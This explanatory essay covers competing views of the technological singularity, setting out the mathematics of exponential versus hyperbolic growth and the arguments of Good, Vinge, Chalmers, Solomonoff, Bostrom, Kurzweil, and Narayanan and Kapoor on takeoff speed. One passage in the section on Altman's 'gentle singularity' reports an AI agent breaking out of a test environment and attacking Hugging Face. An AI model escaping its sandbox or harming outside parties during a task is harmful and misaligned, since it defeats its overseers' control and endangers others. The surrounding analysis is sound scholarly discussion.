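# The Singularity as a Short Transition, and How It Differs from Continued Exponential Progress

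## What the Singularity claim adds to exponential growth

The technological singularity, or the Singularity, is a predicted transformation of the world by greater-than-human intelligence. In the best-known versions, that intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI), and in many it arrives through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which is then better at building the next. Some writers use the term for a single short period, unlike anything before it, in which self-improving machines transform the world, while others use it for the point technology will reach if it just continues on the steady exponential course they believe it has followed so far.

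In 2026 the word "singularity" spread from futurist writing into company announcements, several of which Kahn (2026) collected in *Welcome to the singularity*. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Elon Musk said in January that it had begun, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in the "foothills". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, lectured on the subject at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting and wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

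These people use different definitions, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others. Kahn reports that Clark used the novelist Vernor Vinge's definition, the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people will struggle to match. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained Altman's remark as a claim that the technology can now improve itself. Yet Altman's 2025 essay described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. The Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Sandberg listed nine meanings of it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, reports that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. Most of the confusion is about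 growth, and simple arithmetic clears up much of it.

### Why an exponential curve has no special point

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage rate of growth stays constant, so that every doubling takes the same time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 5 years reaches 2 at year 5, 4 at year 10, 8 at year 15 and 1,024 at year 50. The yearly additions keep getting larger, but the quantity still doubles in the five years after year 50, just as it did in the first five.

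On an ordinary graph, a quantity that doubles every five years seems to stay flat for a long time and then shoot upward at a bend. The bend comes from the choice of scale. On a graph that runs from year 0 to year 50, the curve stays in the bottom sixteenth until year 30. If the graph is extended to year 100, the curve stays in the bottom sixteenth until year 80, and the value for year 50, which was at the top of the first graph, is now at about a thousandth of the graph's height. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same distance, the curve is a straight line.

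An exponential trend cannot by itself give a date for the Singularity. The date has to come from a threshold defined separately from the curve, such as the level at which machines match people. Crossing that threshold might matter a great deal, but it does not require acceleration. In the simplest model Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line and eventually exceeds it.

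Growth that eventually levels off has a special point halfway to its ceiling, where progress is fastest and begins to slow. Some early futurists called that point "the Singularity," which is close to the opposite of what most people now mean by the term.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. For example, a quantity that equals 1/(1 − 0.1t) after t years starts at 1 and first doubles after 5 years. Its second doubling takes 2.5 years, its third 1.25 and its fourth 0.625. The sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … is exactly 10, and at year 10 the formula divides by zero.

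| Level | Year in which the exponential quantity gets there | Year in which the hyperbolic quantity gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 16 | 20 | 9.375 |
| 1,024 | 50 | 9.99 |
| Infinity | never | 10 |

Year 10 is a mathematical singularity, the finite date at which a growth equation reaches infinity. There is little sign of it early on. For the first five years the hyperbolic quantity is smaller than the exponential one, and at year 2.5 they differ by only about 6 percent (1.33 against 1.41). Noisy measurements from those years would fit either curve, which makes it hard to forecast from historical data.

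One equation describes both curves: rate of improvement = constant × level^p. The power p is the growth exponent. If p is 1, doubling the level doubles the improvement per year, and growth is exponential. In the hyperbolic example p is 2, so doubling the level quadruples the improvement per year. Sandberg notes that the level reaches infinity at a finite date for any p above 1, but the date depends heavily on how far above 1 it is. If the level starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 percent a year, it reaches infinity in 10 years when p is 2, 100 years when p is 1.1, and 1,000 years when p is 1.01.

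Double-exponential growth is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. Suppose successive doublings take 5 years, then 5/2, then 5/3, then 5/4, and so on. Each doubling is quicker than the last and the percentage growth rate rises without limit, but the total time also grows without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Sandberg finds this form in the growth model of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. If "progress is accelerating" means only that each year adds more than the year before, it is true of exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth, so it does not distinguish between them.

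Sandberg includes infinite progress among the nine meanings but remarks that few, if any, of the people who write about the subject find it plausible. He compares it to the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity, which mark the places where the theory stops applying. In a growth model, the date at which the quantity becomes infinite is likewise a sign that something the equation leaves out, perhaps a shortage of resources or a change to another kind of growth, will become important before then. The quantity cannot become infinite at year 10, but that is no evidence against the model at year 8, when the quantity has already reached 5.

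### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

Arguments about the Singularity often depend on whether change will be "discontinuous", a word people use in at least three senses. One is the mathematical singularity, which is a feature of an equation.

Another is a trend break, a jump well above the past trend. The research project AI Impacts measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) gives the example of chess programs, which gained a little over five years of progress at once in 2007. That is a small break by the project's standards, since its *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts a jump as moderate from 10 years and large from 100.

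The size of a break, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on the pace before it. An overnight eightfold leap equals 15 years of progress if the quantity had been doubling every 5 years, but only 3 years if it had been doubling every year, which is too small to make the list. The size also depends on which curve the observer extends. AI Impacts acknowledges using judgment to choose the curve, which is hard to avoid because a leap above an exponential trend may fall exactly on a hyperbolic one.

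Change can also be smooth and still happen quickly. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is still too steep to ski safely. The essay is discussing a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI systems go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Researchers call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the takeoff, and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. These labels can be misleading, because even the "slow takeoff" that AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted ends in hyperbolic growth, as AISafety.info points out.

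A claim of discontinuity can be true in one of these senses and false in the others. The 2007 jump in chess was a trend break, but it involved no mathematical singularity and did not change life outside chess. A quantity that has always doubled every month has no mathematical singularity and breaks no trend, yet it grows about a thousandfold in ten months. The hyperbolic example has a mathematical singularity, and near the end it climbs from 100 to 1,000 in about 33 days. But it never breaks its trend, because anyone who had identified the right curve at year 5 could have predicted year 9 exactly. Two people who seem to disagree about whether the Singularity will be "sudden" may be using the word in different senses.

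### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" came into this subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an account of the mathematician's life and work that his friend Stanislaw Ulam published the year after he died. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. His summary doesn't make clear which of them chose the word, and it mentions neither thinking machines nor any growth equation.

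Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, added machines to the idea. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had been speaking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the Singularity was the creation of superhuman intellect, without which the world would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". To explain how such intellect could arise, he quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had used the term "intelligence explosion" for recursive self-improvement that quickly goes far beyond human ability.

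The two claims were thus already distinct in 1993, although Vinge's wording made them easy to confuse. He called the event "an exponential runaway", but the process he described, in which better minds create still better ones at ever shorter intervals, is faster than exponential if each generation brings the same proportional gain.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil applied the word to a long, smooth acceleration of technology, with human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045. Reporters still conflate his version with Vinge's. Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, attributes to Kurzweil the idea of "an unmistakable break" after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That is hard to reconcile with his giving dates decades ahead, and Sandberg classes him under accelerating change.

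### Yudkowsky's three schools

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was annoyed that people muddled different ideas of the Singularity together. His essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, sorts them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School and its advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
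| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up; the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies with fair precision. |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the resulting future will differ in kind from the past. | Only an equally smart mind could know what a superhuman one would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
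| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds that are smarter can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because the historical curve reflects progress made by brains running at the speed of human neurons. If much faster minds take over the research, the old curve should no longer hold.

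The event-horizon claim also conflicts with the claim of a rapid ascent to superintelligence if "absolutely unpredictable" is meant literally, because a rapid ascent is itself a prediction. The event-horizon claim seems to be the one that needs revising. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play at its level. But a weak player who can't guess any of its moves can still predict who will win.

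The conflict between smooth curves and an explosion is harder to settle, because a chain reaction is both. Yudkowsky's condition for a runaway is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. In a bomb, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor in each generation, with each generation taking about the same time. This growth is explosive because the doubling time is a tiny fraction of a second. Yudkowsky's strong claim therefore requires a trend break or a very short transition, and probably both, but not a mathematical singularity. His mention of physical limits suggests that he did not expect one.

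Every side assumes feedback, so feedback alone cannot decide the matter either. Exponential growth itself results from feedback, in which a higher level brings proportionally more improvement, and the accelerating-change school starts from the observation that technology feeds on itself. The disagreement is about how strong the feedback is and how quickly it runs. Sandberg reports that Kurzweil, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, said he found it difficult to justify a growth exponent above 1 for knowledge on theoretical grounds. In his own review, however, Sandberg finds that models generally give an exponent above 1 wherever the production of knowledge has economies of scale.

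Does feedback in self-improving systems produce something that ordinary progress would not? An AI system that helps to design its successor might push the exponent above 1. It might instead leave the exponent unchanged and shorten each doubling from years to weeks. Or it might do neither, since people have long used tools to make better tools, and the trend already includes the effect of doing so.

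## The case for a short transition driven by self-improving machines

Most people who expect self-improving machines to do more than prolong the existing trend build on one paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Machine design is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

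### From "better machines" to "explosion"

The definition leaves open whether anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the rest of his argument concerns what would follow if such a machine were built, and does not depend on when that happens.

Good's claim that the machine could design something better than itself needs more argument than he gave. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies it in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can be no better than the best machine people can design. Because it surpasses people at design, it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. But Good compared his machine with any single person, while the people who build AI systems work in large groups. A machine that outdoes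 every engineer individually might still be a worse designer than ten thousand engineers together. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, treated these two levels of ability as separate milestones. He guessed that getting from one to the other, by making ten thousand copies of the first machine, would take about ten years.

Self-improvement leads to an explosion only if each successor is sufficiently better and arrives soon enough. Suppose every machine takes twenty years to design a successor that is 1 percent better. Each machine is better than the last, without end, as Good's argument requires, but ability doubles only about every 1,400 years.

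Three years earlier, Good (1962) explained in a note in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition compares the rate of progress with past rates, so a large enough trend break would satisfy it without anything becoming infinite.

Good also had a reason to expect rapid progress. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would produce the latent intelligence of a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. After that, he expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine. If moving from the bottom of the human range to the top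 costs so little extra, a project that reaches the bottom will soon pass the top. But we can infer little from this about the pace beyond Newton, and Good didn't estimate how much better the second machine would be. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, and added that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might get past it.

### A change of inventor

Vinge's more general reason for expecting a break was that something new would be doing the inventing. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a variation only through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can first test an idea in their heads, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such mental trials at much higher speeds. He expected the resulting period to differ from the human past as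 radically as humans differ from the lower animals, and developments that people had thought were a million years away to arrive within a century.

On this view, the record of human invention is a poor guide to what machines will do, just as someone who had carefully measured the pace of evolution up to the first humans would not have forecast the steam engine.

The analogy supports a high eventual speed better than it supports a sudden start. According to Yudkowsky's essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, humans have been the smartest minds on the planet for about a hundred thousand years. They spent almost nine-tenths of that time without farming, and the pace of invention stayed low for a very long time. But Vinge also saw no reason why machine-driven progress would not include creating still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale", whereas early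 humans could not use their inventions to make better brains.

### What each generation gains

Chalmers recast Good's paragraph as an argument with explicit premises, so critics would have to say which premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

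1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers cautiously defines "before long" as "within centuries" and "soon after" as "within decades". Each premise also makes an exception for what he calls defeaters, such as a war or a decision to stop, which keep intelligent systems from using their ability to build others.

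In support of premise 1, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it much faster. Premise 2 depends on whether the method that creates human-level intelligence can be improved to create greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction fails this condition because parents cannot get cleverer children by doing it better. Copying a brain also fails, since a more exact copy is not cleverer. Machine learning, which produces present-day AI, meets the condition because designers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

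The intelligence explosion occurs in premise 3. Suppose the first AI+ is better than its creator by some ratio, say 1.1, and each system creates a successor that is better than itself by at least the same ratio. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, it takes 49 generations to reach. Chalmers bases this continued improvement on the proportionality thesis, which he considers the most crucial assumption in the argument. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold for one kind of system, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

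The thesis could fail even if intelligence had no upper limit. If a 10 percent gain leads to a successor only 5 percent better, which leads to one 2.5 percent better, and so on, every machine improves on the last, but the total gain is only about 21 percent. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks a 10 percent gain would more probably lead to a next step of well over 10 percent. His evidence is that fairly small differences among people seem to have large effects on what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing important. This is some evidence that design ability rises steeply within the human range, but it falls well short of showing that the gains would continue for 49 generations in a row. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the thesis, along with a related argument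 by Nick Bostrom, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. A quantity that grows tenfold at every step, from 1 to 10 to 100, rises by only one unit per step on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the claim to measures that fit ordinary judgments of intelligence. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming, for which any gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have it. Programming ability would then explode, and other abilities would improve only as far as they depend on it. This version is easier to check than a claim about intelligence in general, but it supports a narrower conclusion, because machines could become superhuman programmers without becoming much better at other tasks, such as making peace.

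So far the argument contains no dates. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years, and at one month per generation they take about four years. Chalmers justifies "soon" with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own.

### How long each generation takes

Solomonoff had already looked at what happens when researchers speed up. In the simplest version of the idea, computing speed doubles every two years as long as human engineers do the work. AI systems with human-level ability then take over the work, running on the computers they improve. After two years their computers are twice as fast, so they can do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … is 4, so in this model computing speed becomes infinite four years after the AI systems take over.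 Chalmers quotes this version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who has since marked it obsolete.

Computer speed after t years is 4/(4 − t), which is hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent of 2. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent, as in one of Chalmers's examples, the 49 generations to superintelligence also fit into the four years, but the last must finish in about a fifth of a microsecond. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but he claims that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so the process could go very far before reaching them. If it stopped after ten doublings, computers would have become about a thousand times faster in four years, which would have taken twenty years at the old pace.

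In the model, progress is exponential while people do the research, because people think at the same speed however fast their computers run. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, their speed doubles each time the computers' speed does. This produces an explosion only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. The total of 4 years assumes that every doubling takes two years of research, as the researchers experience it. If each takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, the total is 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8 years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two calendar years and growth is exponential again. If each takes more than twice as much, each doubling takes longer than the last. The model also assumes that every step in making faster computers speeds up along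 with the thinking, but Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, notes practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips.

Solomonoff's own published model relies on more researchers rather than faster ones. Its two equations use c for the size of the computer-science community, human and artificial, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Both variables start at 1.

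- growth of c per year = R × x
- growth rate of x = A × c

R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, scaled so that an R of 1 buys, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff set A so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years, as the human one was doing in 1985. A community of size 2 therefore doubles it in two years. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still.

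The size of the community reaches infinity in four to five years if R is 1, in about 11 years if R is 0.1, and in a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes this take less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the missing money. Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand of them would have cost 100 billion dollars. After forty years of the usual price falls, the ten thousand would cost 100 million dollars. Spending ten million dollars a year on them would then give an R of 0.1, and the community would reach infinite size in about 11 years.

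Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but thought growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely in those 11 years. He said the critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. For technologies nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

Solomonoff strengthened the case in an afterthought to his essay. Human scientists share ideas through speech and writing, which convey very little of what each of them knows, while the parts of one large machine could have fast, complete access to one another. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times the science. Vinge doubted that speed alone would go far. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after living through a thousand years. If he is right, the speed model also requires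 the gains in intelligence that Chalmers describes.

### Where the effort comes from

Bostrom, also a philosopher, put the amount of work and its difficulty into one equation in the book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = design effort ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a system "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". The effort comes from the project building the system, the rest of the world, and the system itself. At first the system contributes almost nothing, but its share grows as it becomes more capable. Bostrom calls the point where it begins to contribute more than everyone else combined the "crossover". After that, each improvement to the system strengthens the main source of further improvement.

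This example uses invented numbers to show how much effect the crossover has by itself. Suppose people supply 10 units of effort a year, and the system supplies a number of units equal to its level, which starts at 1. The crossover comes at level 10, when the two contributions are equal. Resistance starts at 10, and the table shows three ways it might change as the level rises.

| Resistance as the level rises | Year of crossover (level 10) | Year of level 100 | Year of level 1,000 |
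|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.39 |
| Stays the same | 6 | 23 | 45 |
| Rises in proportion | 30 | 760 | 9,500 |

With human effort alone and constant resistance, the system would reach level 100 in year 99. The crossover therefore matters a great deal, but its effect differs between the rows. In the top row, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 2.4 years. In the middle row, it is only exponential, doubling about every seven years. In the bottom row, it becomes linear, even though the system does nearly all the work. All three start at the same speed, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early measurements.

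An explosion therefore requires low or falling resistance after the crossover, or effort that grows faster than the system's level. Solomonoff's essay gives two reasons to expect this. A machine that could read could learn from the world's electronic databases, so its abilities might grow very rapidly without any new discovery. And although the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train, the next would cost very little to make, because the first one's memory could be copied. Both would help most early on, since a machine can read the existing libraries only once.

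Bostrom's equation is more useful for sorting arguments than for making forecasts. Neither intelligence nor resistance has a unit. The equation can give any of the three lengths Bostrom considers for the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence, depending on the numbers chosen: minutes to days, months to years, or decades to centuries.

### The chain-reaction threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, most of which may escape or be absorbed without splitting another nucleus. Whether the reaction dies out or grows depends on how many further splits each split causes on average. If the number is 0.9, one split leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.729, and the reaction dies out after a total of 10 splits. At 0.99 the total is 100. At 1.01 the reaction grows on its own, and by the thousandth generation it is about 20,000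 times its original size.

Yudkowsky's essay applies the same arithmetic to improvements in intelligence. If each improvement to an AI system enables it to find 0.9 further improvements of similar size, each idea from a human researcher leads to ten improvements in total, including the original, but progress stops when the humans stop. If each improvement leads to more than one other, the system goes on improving without them. A small change that moves the system from just below this threshold to just above it makes a very large difference to the outcome, so feedback could be useful for a long time before it produced an explosion.

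The idea of such a threshold is older than Good's paragraph. In the late 1940s von Neumann began to study machines that build other machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his conclusion that there is a critical size of complication, below which machines can build only simpler ones and above which they can build machines more complex than themselves, a process that "can become explosive". Zhang and colleagues think language models are still below a comparable threshold, partly because a model that corrects its own work without an outside check often stops improving after a few rounds. Much of their evidence for this limit on self-correction comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on models far weaker than today's.

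Yudkowsky's condition that the improvements be "of similar magnitude" is as important as their number. If each improvement triggers two more, but each of those is only a third as large, the number of improvements grows forever while their total effect never exceeds three times that of the first. This is the proportionality thesis in another form. Even when the number is above 1, the speed of growth in years depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. Yudkowsky expected progress to move from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors, which is the assumption behind the speed model. He later discussed Good's paragraph under the heading "Growth Rates of Cognitive Reinvestment", in a work where he calls the economics of an intelligence explosion "an open problem".

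### What the view predicts

This view and continued exponential growth predict nearly the same course until machines do much of the design work, after which they differ widely. If ability doubles every two years regardless of who does the research, going from human level to 100 times human level takes about 13 years, and reaching 10,000 times takes another 13. If ability rises with speed, as in the four-year model, the first hundredfold gain takes just under four years and the next takes two weeks.

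Chalmers's cautious version, in which superintelligence follows within decades, is a less distinctive forecast because it would also come true on the 13-year exponential path. He thought it reasonable to say "within years", and his conclusion requires more than the old trend only if the time is that short.

Someone who extends an exponential trend can name a year for human-level AI, but has no reason to expect the doubling time to change afterwards. On the explosion view, the doubling time should start to fall when machines do most of the design work, whatever year that happens. Solomonoff tried to imagine the result for a scientific community a hundred times as large as that of 1985. In his scenario, people would have to absorb relativity, automobiles, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers as if they had all appeared in a single year.

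Vinge expected the start of the Singularity to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters. In his account of a future without the Singularity, engineers fail to automate the design work that further hardware needs, and performance curves begin to level off sometime in the early 2000s. For Vinge, then, steady exponential progress was temporary and would end in either a runaway or stagnation, depending on whether machines could take over the design work.

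If AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, and the doubling time did not fall over several generations, that would count heavily against the prediction of an explosion. Defenders of the prediction could still reply that someone was deliberately holding the systems back. Chalmers thought that if an explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of will to continue or an effort to prevent it.

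## The case that ordinary technological progress continues

Many people expect technology to transform the world but see no reason for its doubling time to fall once machines do the design work. Kurzweil thinks steady exponential growth is enough to transform the world, because anything that keeps doubling eventually becomes very large. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that however quickly AI improves in the laboratory, people and organisations will need decades to put it to use.

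### Kurzweil's smooth curve

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered a critic, the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He wrote that "discussions of infinity are not relevant", although the word "singularity" suggests something infinite. He was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which hides the inside from outside observers. He thought people could still say meaningful things about the world after the Singularity, although the depth of the change would make it difficult to see far. He agreed with Kelly that the Singularity "is not a discrete event".

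His example was Arpanet, the computer network that grew into the internet. When it went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, and then to 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million, and the consequences were far greater. The two stretches look identical on a logarithmic scale, but in a world of six billion people, the first ended with one node for every 75,000 people and the second with one for every 75.

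Seven more doublings would give about ten billion nodes, more than one per person. The count can keep rising after that, since one person can own several devices, but the network can't grow much further by reaching new people. Kurzweil's answer to limits of this kind is that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from single transistors. But he wrote that anyone who extends an exponential trend has to make sure that the technologies to support it are available and will not saturate.

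Kurzweil's threshold for AI is the human brain. He estimated that reproducing its functions would take between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. He used the higher figure to be cautious, and expected the computers of the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than that. For the software, he expected scientists to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, which would be about now. AI has since advanced mainly by training large networks on huge amounts of data instead. This is weak evidence against him, because he offered the brain only as proof that suitable methods exist.

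In the same reply, Kurzweil wrote more ambiguously that the process that creates intelligence "will go into hyper drive" once people can run the methods of human intelligence on ever faster hardware. This could mean that the growth rate will jump, which is the kind of break Good predicted, or only that the yearly gains will become enormous, which is true of any exponential growth that lasts long enough.

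### Why his equation stays finite

The model in Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* suggests something in between. It links W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, to V, the computing power a given sum buys.

- V = constant × W
- growth of W per year = constant × V

More knowledge gives better computers, which produce knowledge faster. Both knowledge and computing power therefore grow exponentially, each at a rate proportional to its current size. Kurzweil then added the amount spent on computation, N, which also grows exponentially.

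- growth of W per year = constant × N × V

Suppose knowledge starts at 1 and doubles every ten years when spending is constant. It reaches 4 after 20 years and 8 after 30. If spending doubles every ten years and the growth rate of knowledge rises in proportion, knowledge reaches about 20 after 20 years and about 1,100 after 30. This growth is double-exponential, but knowledge is still finite at every date.

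Computing power would reach infinity in a finite time only if the feedback between knowledge and computing power were stronger. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, for example, the growth exponent would be 2 and growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil could find no good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. In his equation, the extra acceleration comes from spending, which grows over time regardless of how much people know, so it cannot produce infinite growth in a finite time. The acceleration also cannot last indefinitely if it requires spending on computers to grow faster than the economy. Once spending levels off, the equation gives exponential growth again, at whatever rate it has reached by then.

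In the model, computers contribute to knowledge from the start, in proportion to their power. There is no moment at which they take over the research, and the equations stay the same when AI reaches human level. Readers who think computers affect the pace of research differently when they replace engineers than when they help them will see this as the model's main weakness.

### Altman's gentle version

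Altman (2025) made a similar argument in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" but found the world "much less weird than it seems like it should be". TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him as writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit" as humanity climbs "the long arc of exponential technological progress". He added that the curve always looks vertical when people look forward and flat when they look back.

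Altman was less committed to a constant pace than these lines suggest. He also wrote that if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, the rate of progress would be quite different. A tenfold speed-up in research would break sharply from the trend unless problems became harder at the same rate. His essay therefore describes change that feels smooth but allows that it could become much faster. A smooth transition could also end badly, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, attacked the essay on this point in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thought Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be.

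A gradual singularity is also hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, Altman's version lets people treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Altman said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity," shortly after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not qualify. He would want to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's criteria could show that the singularity has not arrived, but it is difficult to think of a year since 1970 that would not meet Altman's.

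### Fast invention, slow adoption

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, but in the United States it was about 79 that year. Computing power had grown enormously in those two decades without a comparable rise in life expectancy. Someone can correctly predict the growth of computing and still be badly wrong about its effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor's position is about this gap.

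*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes this case. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, rejects a fast takeoff, and regards superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. "Normal" is not meant to be dismissive, since the paper also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe four successive stages by which AI takes effect. Developers improve the models, companies turn the models into products, users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit. If the four took 2, 3, 5 and 20 years (invented figures), the whole process would take 30 years, and making the first stage instantaneous would save only two. Narayanan and Kapoor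 note that factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. They add that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious.

Slow adoption might hold back invention too. Developers of self-driving cars needed experience on real roads and could gather it only as fast as safety allowed. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains the general claim that "every turn of the crank in AI progress" has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous version. If that is right, slow adoption limits the feedback loop as well as its effects on everyone else. But the claim seems much more plausible for driving or medicine than for programming or mathematics, where a system can often check its own work without being deployed.

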